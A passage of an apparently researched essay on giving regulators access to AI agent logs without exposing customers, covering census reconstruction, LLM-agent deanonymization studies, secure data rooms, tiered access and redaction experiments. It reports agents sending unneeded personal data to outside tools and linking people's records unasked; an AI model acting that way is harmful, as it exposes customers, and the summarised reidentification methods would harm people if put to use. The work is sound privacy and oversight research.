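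The chance argument is convincing for these totals, but they are averages, and the average American lived in a block of about 250 people, where most combinations of age and sex turn up anyway. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, random guessing got age and sex right in only 2.6% of cases, while the Bureau matched just over 20% on all four characteristics. Ruggles and Van Riper suggest that most of the remaining errors came from the main table's five-year age groups, which make a guess at the exact age right about one time in five. If so, nearly everything except the exact age was correct. They also say that anyone can easily rearrange that table into individual records with "near-perfect accuracy".

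They also argued that an intruder could not tell the correct records from the wrong ones. In a later reply to a critic, Ruggles said that an investigator would give up after realising that most of the rebuilt data were incorrect. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns people different identities. Abowd and colleagues calculated that only one reconstruction is possible for 70% of blocks, which answers this argument for those blocks.

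*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* objects that guessing a person's race from the majority race on their block is ordinary inference, which census tables are meant to allow. This is fair, but it does not apply to people whose race differs from the majority. An attacker could learn these people's race from the tables only because the tables included their answers.

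The harm is harder to judge. Ruggles and Van Riper say that the census holds little sensitive information and that much of it is available from voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that people may care more about other census answers, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but their experiment did not try to rebuild those answers. For the 2020 census, the Bureau took the risk seriously enough to adopt differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result.

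A regulator that publishes findings about the 60 errors in the invoice case could make the same mistake. Tables of the errors by postcode, day and document type would contain mostly zeros and ones, and a neighbour could combine them as easily as the Yankton tables.

### Language models and the Anthropic interviews

These attacks took specialist skill or days of effort, but agents can now do much of the work from plain instructions. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers. They gave an agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with about half the scores off by a star and the dates off by up to three weeks. Given two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The 2008 method found it 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when set to tolerate three-week errors, and an agent running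 Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time, so GPT-5's advantage came when there were few ratings to match.

Ko and colleagues also gave an agent with web search 40 of the AOL search histories. They left out people who had searched for their own names, but chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the histories were chosen for those repeated searches, one in four is far too high an estimate for AOL users in general.

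The best-known recent case involves 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which its AI asked professionals how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out 24 of the 125 scientists as having discussed published work, and an agent to search the web for each publication. Li checked the seven matches to which the agent gave the highest confidence and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. A paper with several authors does not show which of them gave the interview, but some of the six scientists discussed a thesis, which has one author.

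Li alerted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it withdraw the data and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and knew to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the AI interviewer had assured people in the general-workforce group that it would not personally attribute their answers to them. Anthropic clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing more. Its reply also did not address third parties, such as colleagues whom some scientists criticised and who had not consented.

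Other researchers then tried to identify people from the same interviews. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those correct. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 people, or 3.4%. None of these teams had the participants' real names, so they counted matches by their own judgement or by agreement between runs. The 3.4% figure is still the most useful for anyone planning a similar release, because it covers the full set of interviews rather than a promising subset.

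### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and account handles, then asked an agent to work out who each person was. It identified 67% of them (recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

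The researchers also built a system that compares a profile with a large pool of accounts and gives a confidence score, so that an attacker can discard weak matches. Given a LinkedIn profile and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found the right account 45.1% of the time at 99% precision. A version of the Netflix method found it 0.1% of the time. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart and treated each period as a separate account. The system matched about a third of the pairs at 99% precision.

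The method did much worse using only opinions about films. When matching users across Reddit's film forums, it found 8.5% of them at 90% precision. The figure rose from 3.1% for users who had discussed only one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more of the same films.

These tests probably overstate the danger to an average user. People who link their accounts in public are easier to find than people who are trying to hide, and every target had a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues therefore modelled a case in which only one target in 10,000 had a match. A simpler version of their system still found at least 9% of the targets who had a match, at 90% precision.

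Wen and Li tested whether removing names makes people harder to identify. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best of the 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training. The researchers then ran 143 interviews whose subjects had been identified by at least one set-up through standard software that masks names. The average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one model. The software left phrases that gave someone's role, project and dates unchanged.

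Everyone in this test had a public presence online, and the extent of that presence mattered. Counting only confident answers, the models identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors, perhaps because a professor's publications point to one person while a film's credits list many. When the right name was in the search results but a model chose someone else, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. That person could then be blamed for someone else's private messages.

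### What remains in a trace without names

An agent's trace contains much of the same material, because tool arguments are often search queries like those in the AOL file. In new results from Duan and colleagues, models that saw only the names and order of the tools guessed 14.53% of users' attributes correctly, which was worse than guessing with no trace. Adding the arguments raised this to 27.71%, slightly more than with the complete trace. Sharing the sequence of tools without the arguments therefore protects users fairly well against this kind of profiling, although row counts can still identify a customer.

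The traces a regulator most wants to read tend to be unusual, which makes them easy to recognise. Ana's husband knows they separated in March and may know that her lawyer asked for three invoices. If he saw her trace with "C-17" in place of her name, he could recognise it without any AI.

Ko and colleagues tested whether people could be identified from real ChatGPT conversations. They masked names, e-mail addresses and file paths in 30 conversations and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent identified one person by combining clues about workplace, research topic, location and the timing of events. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. The agent could only partly narrow down who wrote the other conversations. Most customers of an ordinary company have a smaller public record than a researcher, so strangers are probably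 less likely to identify them, but relatives, neighbours and colleagues don't need a public record to do so.

An overseer needs software to read 50,000 traces, and may also identify people by accident when using it. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables that had one person in common and asked an ordinary business question about them. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%, without being asked to. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5. It also lowered the agents' success at the task, from 97% to 92% for Claude 4.5 and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5. That loss seems acceptable for an auditor.

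Masking that works when a company shares a log may fail later. In Wen and Li's test on 143 interviews, before any masking, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. People also keep publishing details about themselves, which gives later attackers more to match. A company cannot recall a stolen or leaked log, just as AOL could not recall its file, so it should expect anyone who obtains a copy in a few years to have better tools than today's.

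## Choosing who sees which records, and where

A company can let overseers read a log in a secure room instead of sending them copies. A secure room is a physical or virtual place where approved people can analyse data but not take it away. Statistical agencies have used this approach for decades. The US Census Bureau first swore in outside researchers to work on its confidential records in 1982, according to the American Economic Association's *The Evolving Federal Data Ecosystem* (2024). It now operates 37 secure rooms, according to its *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page. Most are on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks, and researchers use them to analyse the individual answers behind published tables.

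### How a researcher gets into a census data centre

A researcher starts by writing a proposal. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require it to explain why public data cannot answer the question, name every dataset, and describe the statistical models and the results the researcher hopes to take away. Reviewers then look for "thin cells", groups so small that a figure about them could expose a member. For instance, results for one industry in one county might rest on two or three firms.

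The research must also mainly benefit the Census Bureau, because the law allows outsiders in only to help with the Bureau's own work. The guidelines list 13 acceptable benefits, and most applicants offer new estimates about the population. A study of children raised by their grandparents, for example, could also show that a survey needs new questions about who looks after whom. The purpose must be statistical, meaning that the research describes groups. Nobody may use the records to regulate a business, enforce a law or make a decision about one person.

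Once the Census Bureau approves the project, each researcher applies for Special Sworn Status. The Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes fingerprinting, a background check and an interview. Applicants must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years, and they cannot work on the project from abroad. They swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. The Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists the penalty for disclosing confidential information as a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both. The census statute caps the fine at $5,000, but a general federal law on fines may override that cap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

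Researchers at the centre use computers without hard drives to log in to the Bureau's servers, where the census files stay. The computers have no internet or e-mail, and nobody may bring in a laptop or USB stick. Researchers may keep a phone with them, but only to play music they have already downloaded. Except in an emergency, they must not let anyone else into the lab, including cleaners and colleagues who have forgotten their badges. Looking through the records out of curiosity is illegal. Some experienced researchers can work remotely on projects that use no tax data.

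The Bureau reviews everything that leaves the lab, including handwritten notes, which researchers must type up and submit. Until it clears a result, they may not discuss it outside the lab, even to tell a co-author whether an effect was positive. Researchers report how many people or firms each figure is based on, and officials check that no group is too small. The officials also keep a running total across requests, because tables that are safe on their own can reveal individuals when combined, as the reconstruction of the 2010 census showed. Results need an extra review if they include more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in it. The Bureau e-mails the cleared results to the researcher.

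### Waiting times, fees and complaints

In 2025, the 16 statistical agencies that share an application system took an average of 53 days to review a proposal for one agency's data and 129 days if it involved several agencies (NCSES, *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). Getting sworn status then takes at least three to four months, and a typical output review takes about six weeks. A researcher using one agency's data can therefore expect a first result six to seven months after submitting a proposal, plus the time the analysis takes.

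Those averages come from a year in which four agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets. Researchers submitted 317 applications that year, down from an average of about 437 a year over the previous two years. Two of the four agencies, which cover education and tax statistics, were still turning applicants away in June 2026, according to NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026).

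The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly, but the institutions that host the centres often do. The University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees* page lists a customary charge of $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, which researchers can avoid if their university belongs to the local consortium. Other agencies charge for their own data, including the BEA, which compiles the national accounts and charges about $7,700 for a project's first year and about $2,000 for each later year. The national health statistics agency charges at least $3,000 and may add $1,800 for sworn status, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*. Linking a researcher's own file of named people to census records costs at least $25,000.

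Sarathy and boyd interviewed 15 staff members, administrators, researchers and funders for *The Gift of Federal Statistics*, and concluded that access is unpredictable, bureaucratic and inequitable. According to a 2024 American Economic Association session, the centres suit projects that can take several years and accept an uncertain outcome. Early-career researchers often can't do this, so they may settle for worse data. Grant-makers also tend to want preliminary results, which are expensive to get from confidential records. *Restricted-Access Data in Economics* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2025) found that use of the data is growing but remains largely limited to established researchers at prestigious institutions. The model can still work on a large scale, since the centres had 572 active projects in September 2023.

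### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies in Britain, Australia and elsewhere plan this kind of access with the Five Safes, a checklist that splits a hard decision into five easier ones. Felix Ritchie and colleagues at Britain's Office for National Statistics devised it in the early 2000s.

| Check | Question | In a census centre | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A statistical purpose that benefits the Bureau | The regulator's three questions, in writing |
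| Safe people | Will these people protect the data? | Background check, oath and yearly training | Named staff with a legal duty of secrecy |
| Safe settings | Where can they use the data? | The Bureau's servers, with no internet | A secure room for anything that customers wrote |
| Safe data | How much do the records reveal? | No names or addresses, but most other details | Pseudonyms for most runs, full text for a few |
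| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Review of every figure and note | Review of counts, notes and quotations |

Each check is a matter of degree, and being strict on one can make up for being lenient on another. Census researchers can see detailed records because the Bureau tightly controls the room and the results. With a public file, the publisher can't control who uses the data or how, so all the protection has to come from what it removes.

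In the copyright case over ChatGPT logs, OpenAI redacted the chats heavily, even though only approved people could read them, in an offline room. With those controls, lighter redaction would probably have been safe enough, and the publishers could have searched the chats from the start.

### OpenSAFELY: sending code to the records

OpenSAFELY lets researchers study health records in England without seeing them. A team at the University of Oxford built it in 2020 with companies that store family doctors' records, at first to study covid. A researcher writes a program and tests it on made-up patients. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records inside the companies' data centres, and trained checkers review the tables before releasing them. Its first large study measured how the risk of dying from covid varied with age, deprivation and existing illnesses, using the records of 17 million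 adults, nearly 11,000 of whom had died from it. American statistical agencies are exploring a similar approach, in which researchers develop their code on synthetic census files.

OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of every program that runs on the records, and researchers must publish their code. Patients and doctors can therefore see what anyone has asked about them.

An AI company could accept programs from overseers in the same way. The regulator in the invoice case could send one that counts how often a database timeout led to a search by surname and postcode. The count would show whether the fault was present in far more than 60 runs, without anyone having to read a customer's message.

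This method is weaker when the answer depends on what a text means. OpenSAFELY works with coded entries for diagnoses and prescriptions and leaves out doctors' free-text notes. To find out how often the agent noticed that it was taking a risk, the regulator would need a language model to label the reasoning in each trace, and it could not check those labels without reading some of the text. The regulator would also have to wait until the investigation ended to publish its queries, because the company could tell from them what the regulator suspected.

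### Vetted researchers and the EU's Digital Services Act

The organisations behind the census centres and OpenSAFELY want researchers to use their data, but Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant for holders who might prefer to refuse. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as election interference or damage to public health. Before the Act, access depended on the platforms' voluntary schemes, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

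Researchers apply to a national regulator rather than to the platform. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data they ask for. It has 80 working days to check an application and draw up a request to the platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. Most requests go through Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because Meta, X, TikTok and Google have their EU bases in Ireland.

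The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it has no access to the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the researchers' need, and the regulator decides.

The scheme has started slowly. National regulators began assessing applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had obtained no data, according to a European Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving as guidance developed. The Commission and national regulators met the platforms on 19 May to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds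 roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

Some applicants had already failed by then. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) drew lessons for future applicants from their rejected request. Researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with regulators had warned in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained. Nearly seven months without any data is a poor start, even for a new procedure that was bound to be slow at first. A legal right of access is of little use in an urgent investigation if the regulator needs months to process each request.

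### Where the census model breaks down

Much of the census model would suit agent logs. A log holder can keep the traces on a server that nobody can copy from, admit named people for one written purpose, record what they open, and have someone check what they take out. Other parts, starting with who is in charge, would not work.

The Census Bureau can decide who gets access because most of the researchers are not investigating the Bureau. An AI company with the same powers could turn away its critics or delay their findings during output checking. The requirement to benefit the data holder would also make no sense in an investigation of that holder. The Bureau's rules allow for such investigations, since people can get sworn status if federal law requires them to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau.

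For agent logs, a regulator or another independent body should decide who gets access, as under Article 40. The company could have a few days to flag trade secrets in the overseer's notes, but someone else should rule on its objections. The company should not be able to see what the overseer searches for. If the two sides do not trust each other, an independent organisation could run the secure room, though this adds another place where data could leak.

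Free text is harder to check before release than statistics. Census officials can count the people behind an average, but a quotation comes from a single run and, as with Ana's separation, can identify someone without naming them. A checker therefore has to read every quotation and consider who might recognize the person. Overseers can make this easier by quoting the agent instead of the customer. For example, if the agent wrote that a surname and postcode would be enough, the regulator can publish that sentence without exposing anyone.

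Census procedures are also far too slow for most incidents. A company that keeps its logs for only the six months that the EU's AI Act will require could lawfully delete the relevant traces before an investigator finished the census process. A regulator should order the company on the first day to preserve them.

Reviewing proposals and vetting people take up more than three-quarters of the census wait. An overseer can shorten its own wait by vetting its staff and agreeing standard terms with large log holders before anything goes wrong. Output checks can be quicker too. The Bureau won't rush them to meet a conference or project deadline, but it has a faster route for results that show only whether an effect was positive or negative and whether it was statistically significant. Checkers of agent logs could use a similar route to clear simple counts within a day.

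Finally, an overseer may need to act on a single case. If the regulator in the invoice case wants to penalise the company, it may have to show a court what happened in Ana's run. Rules like the Census Bureau's would prevent this, because census officials can never release information about a particular person or business, and courts cannot admit census reports as evidence without the consent of whoever supplied them. The rules for the secure room should let the regulator take out a redacted extract for the court and require it to record everyone who receives a copy. This exception should be narrow, because customers who fear disclosure might stop giving an agent the information it needs. The Census Bureau is strict partly because people would stop answering its surveys for the same reason.

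### Access levels proposed for AI evaluators

Proposals for outside access to AI companies have mostly concerned people who test models, and their needs differ from those of people who read customers' traces. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify the details. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

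At the first level, evaluators can question the model, read its chain of thought, turn off its safety filters and try a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also see the system instructions and a list of safeguards. The second level lets them train the model further on their own data, see the probability it assigned to each word, and read a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. The third level gives them access to the model's internal calculations and to the full reports and transcripts of the company's tests. Evaluators get at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

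Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could readily provide the second level. In January 2026, they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Evaluators also often had little time. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These levels mainly reflect the danger to the company, so they are a poor guide to the danger to its customers. The chain of thought is at the lowest level because the evaluators wrote the prompts themselves and the reasoning is about nobody else, but in Ana's trace the chain of thought could mention her separation. Transcripts of the company's tests are at the highest level because they might reveal dangerous methods, even though they may contain no information about customers. A company should therefore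 decide on access to customers' traces separately, even for evaluators who work inside it. It could reasonably let someone examine every part of a model without showing them any customer's trace.

Treating time as part of access is still worth copying, because a company that opens 1,000 traces for three days has in practice shared only the ones the overseer can read in that time.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest that auditors work in reading rooms like those used for intelligence and nuclear secrets. They were responding to leaks of AI models, including one in January 2024 from the French company Mistral, which had reportedly shared the model with business partners. Visitors to the rooms would hand over their phones, the walls would block sound and radio signals, and guards would stand outside. A milder option is a laptop with no working ports that can connect only to the company's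 research system. They left the costs to future work and did not know whether such a room would slow auditors down by 20% or by a factor of ten.

A reading room protects a model better than it protects a log. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, typically takes up about 140 gigabytes, which nobody can memorise or copy out by hand. But Ana's separation fits in one sentence, which a reader can remember. The room prevents bulk copying of logs, but only the reader's sense of duty and fear of punishment protect the contents of a single trace.

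### Five tiers for agent logs

Tiered access gives different people different levels of detail under different conditions. The tiers below include a query system modelled on OpenSAFELY's and a secure room modelled on those at the census centres. An independent body should approve access to tiers 2 to 5, unless the overseer has a legal power to demand the records.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What may leave | What it can answer | In the invoice case |
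|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public statistics | Anyone | Everything, since a checker has cleared it for publication | How common a problem is | The final number of errors in 50,000 runs |
| 2. Queries on the full log | Approved researchers, auditors and regulators | Checked counts and tables | Anything a program can count | How many timeouts led to a surname search |
| 3. Selected fields from every run | Named staff of a regulator or auditor | The chosen fields, but only to the overseer's own secure system | Which runs went wrong, by the overseer's definition | How often the error happened, and whether it continued after the fix |
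| 4. Redacted traces in a secure room | Named people with a written question and a duty of secrecy | Checked notes, counts and short quotations | How and why the agent acted | Why it happened, from 60 failed runs and 60 comparison runs |
| 5. Raw traces in a secure room | A few vetted people who face penalties for disclosure | Checked findings, and a redacted extract if a case needs evidence | Whether pseudonyms or redaction hid something important | A check of a few dozen runs against the originals |

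An overseer should begin with the lowest tier that could answer its question and go higher only for the runs that need it. A tier 2 query would give the regulator a single count of errors, but that count might include innocent mismatches, such as a lawyer's authorised request. The regulator can use tier 3 to find which runs contain a mismatch and tier 4 to open the doubtful ones.

If it reads 120 redacted traces for the second question and 40 raw ones as a check, its staff will see text from at most 160 of the 50,000 runs (about 0.3%), plus any doubtful cases. Privacy doesn't require a tier for the tests on invented customers, though their traces may still contain trade secrets.

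To move from tier 3 to tier 4, the regulator needs a run number that appears in both, and that number also lets it link the two sets of records. Tier 3 rows should therefore contain only the run number and the pseudonyms. If they also gave the exact time of each request, anyone who knew when Ana wrote to the company could find her row and then use its run number to find her trace.

The full set of tiers would be expensive for a small deployer, mainly because running other people's programs safely on a live log takes skilled engineers. Such a company could skip tier 2, send the regulator a spreadsheet of pseudonyms, and let two of the regulator's officials read the chosen traces on an offline laptop in a meeting room. An independent checker would review the officials' notes before they leave.

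## Removing identities while keeping the evidence

In the invoice case, the company has to remove its customers' identities from the failed runs before the regulator reads them. The regulator needs to see that the person who asked for the invoices and the person they belonged to were different people, but it doesn't need to know that they were Ana and Andre. If the company replaces both names with "[NAME]", the trace shows only that [NAME] asked for invoices and received the invoices of [NAME], so the regulator can't tell that one customer received another's invoices.

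Xu and colleagues measured this problem on artificial traces with the same kind of error. Ordinary redaction often destroyed the evidence and still left the customer identifiable. Two less common methods kept the evidence and hid the customer from software that searched for names and account details.

### How the experiment tested evidence and privacy

The researchers built three small data-processing workflows with invented customers. One selects a customer's records from a file, one reconciles customers' totals, and one adds up transactions for a report. They introduced seven types of fault: wrong file-reading settings, outdated references, incomplete scans, the wrong way of writing results, changed amounts, records from the wrong customer, and records from several customers mixed together. Of the 240 runs in the main study, 210 contained a fault. Scripts carried out these runs, while a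 smaller follow-up used a language model.

The researchers prepared every trace for sharing in 15 ways. A diagnostic program read one version at a time and could change up to two settings in one stage of the workflow. Other software then reran the workflow with those changes and compared the output with a correct answer that the diagnostic program was never given. This test is demanding because detecting a fault is not enough to fix it. Twenty of the faults left the output correct, so a program that changed nothing would have scored 20 out of 210.

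To test privacy, the researchers used an attacking program to try to identify, from the same versions, which of 32 possible customers the run was meant to serve. The program searched for each customer's identifiers, including encoded and rewritten forms. The researchers counted a customer as identified only if that customer scored higher than all the others.

### One wrong-customer error in five versions

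In one run, the workflow should have selected 64 records belonging to customer A. Its filter selected customer B instead, so the output contained 16 of B's records.

| Version of the trace | Evidence about ownership | Output after the attempted repair | What the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The request names A, and the records name B | A's 64 records | A, tied with two other customers |
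| Pattern-based redaction | Placeholders for both customers | B's 16 records | A alone |
| Field removal | None, since the fields naming the customers are gone | B's 16 records | A, tied with B |
| Comparison facts | No record belongs to the requested customer | A's 64 records | Nobody |
| Pseudonyms for this run only | The request and the records have different pseudonyms | A's 64 records | Nobody |

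Pattern-based redaction finds text in a recognisable format, such as an e-mail address or a phone number, and replaces it with a placeholder. Two placeholders could refer to the same person or to different people, so the diagnostic program could not determine whether the records belonged to the right customer, and it made no changes. Redaction also missed customer A's e-mail address, which remained in encoded form inside a notification. A was easier to identify than in the raw trace because redaction had removed the other customers who tied with A there.

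A comparison fact is the result of a comparison that the log holder's software makes before sharing the trace. In this example, the fact was that none of the records belonged to the requested customer. The diagnostic program could repair the fault without knowing who A was, because it only had to set the filter to "requested". A regulator can likewise establish, without seeing the requester's account number, that an agent should have used it.

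### What redaction lost and what it left behind

| Version of the trace | Correct outputs (of 210 faults) | Customers identified (of 240) | Traces that still exposed the customer's identifier (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Field removal | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Settings, counts and errors only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
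| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms for one run only | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction hid all 60 faults in which the output contained another customer's records. It also hid ten of the 30 changed amounts, because the program could no longer match source records to the customer who had made the request. The attacker still identified 225 of the 240 customers. The attacker identified fewer from the raw traces, but only because those traces named several customers and the attacker could not tell which one had made the request.

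A weak attack would have made the redaction look safer than it was. An attacking program that could decode web addresses and base64, but could not handle variations such as "at" written for "@", identified only 49 customers from the redacted traces.

Presidio and Scrubadub are free tools that find and mask personal data. With their default settings, both left so many identifiers in place that the diagnostic program and the attacker could often still compare the customers.

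Sharing only settings, counts and errors kept the customers hidden from this attack but revealed none of the 60 ownership faults. Some public collections of agent traces have taken a similar approach. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that TraceLab, a set of traces from 43 programmers, was released without the prompts, tool inputs and agent output. Researchers can still use the traces to study how much computing agents use, but not to check whether an agent opened the wrong person's file.

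In the follow-up, a small language model ran a workflow 144 times. The diagnostic program detected all 36 ownership faults when it used comparison facts, but none when it used traces with pattern-based redaction or with fields removed. The attacker identified 113 customers from the redacted traces and 137 from those with fields removed. Even when it could read only the model's explanations, tool calls and tool responses, the attacker found the customer's identifier in 127 of the 144 traces with fields removed.

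### Row counts and links between traces

None of the 15 versions stopped an attacker who knew how many records each customer had, because every version included the number of rows the filter had selected. If that number was 64 and only one customer had 64 records, the attacker could identify that customer. This worked for 97 of the 240 runs in every version.

Xu and colleagues then removed seven counters from the version with comparison facts, including the numbers of rows, bytes and distinct keys. The attack found nobody, and the diagnostic program still produced all 210 correct outputs. They did not try this with pseudonymised traces, where it would probably be less effective because those traces still contain the records, which a reader could count.

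They also tested whether an attacker could tell that two traces concerned the same customer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every matching pair looked more alike than every non-matching pair. When each customer kept one pseudonym across all the runs, the score was 1 in all three workflows. When the pseudonyms changed with every run, it was 0.5 in the reconciliation workflow, 0.875 in the file workflow and 0.963 in the workflow that added up transactions. Comparison facts gave the same scores in the first two workflows but 0.659 in the last.

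Changing the pseudonyms therefore helps, but other details can still connect traces. Digests may be what connects them. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so the same file always produces the same code. The matching pairs also shared input data, which probably made them easier to connect than two separate requests from one customer would be.

### A second program and the limits of the study

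The same researchers designed both the comparison facts and the diagnostic program, so the facts might have suited that program unusually well. They therefore wrote a second program that worked differently and tested it on a separate set of 42 faults. It produced correct outputs for all 42 when given either raw traces or pseudonyms, for 39 when given comparison facts, and for 28 when given either kind of redaction.

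In two of the three failures with comparison facts, the trace recorded that the workflow could not read a file but omitted the column separator setting. In the third, the facts showed that the total amounts in the source and the output differed. This was a side effect of selecting the wrong customer, but the program tried to correct the amounts as well, found two equally good repairs and chose neither. Comparison facts help only with questions that someone thought of beforehand, so they suit counting known errors, while pseudonyms are better for an investigation that may turn up something new.

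The study used synthetic data, three workflows and a limited set of possible repairs. The software that added the pseudonyms knew every identifier format that the attacker would search for, so the scores of zero show only that it replaced those formats thoroughly. No language model tried to identify the customers. The workflows also included no messages about things like a separation or a lawyer, which real customers often mention to agents.

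### How agents spread personal data

Personal data can turn up almost anywhere in a trace. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested agents on 100 scenarios per model. In 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, the agents sent outside tools sensitive data that the task did not require. Such data appeared in the system logs even more often, because the agents had written about it in their reasoning.

Those were models from 2024, but newer ones also disclose too much. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave agents 389 tasks on working e-mail, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. The agent's final action disclosed protected information in 33.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 58.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Asking agents to respect privacy lowered the average disclosure rate across five models only from 46.8% to 43.0%. A second model that checked outgoing messages lowered it to 17.8%.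 This check did not change what the agent read, so the protected details stayed in the trace even when the check blocked their disclosure.

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) found in *AUDAGENT* that many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to handle Social Security numbers through outside tools, so anyone cleaning a log should expect to find these numbers in the tool calls.

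### How well software finds personal data in free text

Search patterns work well for data with a fixed format but badly for almost everything else. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 pieces of agent traces. Patterns found 8% of the leaks, and adding software that recognises names raised this to 18%. Adding a language model as well raised it to 93.4%, with 4.8% of harmless pieces wrongly flagged. Most leaks were paraphrases. For example, a model might write that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of copying the diagnosis code.

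In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested three tools on 560 short texts with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Presidio found every Social Security number and IP address and 95.1% of people's names, but only 45.7% of locations. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, found 77.7% of names and 54.3% of credit card numbers. It often mistook card numbers for Social Security numbers, which matters less for redaction because the software would mask the number anyway. The researchers counted a detail as found even if the tool marked only part of it, so real redaction would leave some fragments behind. They recommend combining tools, since each misses different things.

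Larger language models do much better on the most sensitive details. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. For a group of details that included health, religion, criminal offences and birth dates, Presidio found 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. For partial details, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, the figures were 2% and 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still missed nearly a quarter of the most sensitive details, so a person needs to check its work, though newer models may well do better.

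Overall scores are hard to interpret because they depend on what a test counts as personal data. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten datasets covering 48 categories of data. All eight published tools it tested scored below 0.14 out of 1, but several were general tools for recognising names and were not designed to find most of those categories.

A test with missing labels can also overstate a tool's accuracy, because the tool loses no marks for failing to detect unlabelled data. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) relabelled a test set from Nvidia and found that 29% of the examples with an IP address had no label for it, nearly always because the address was inside a web link.

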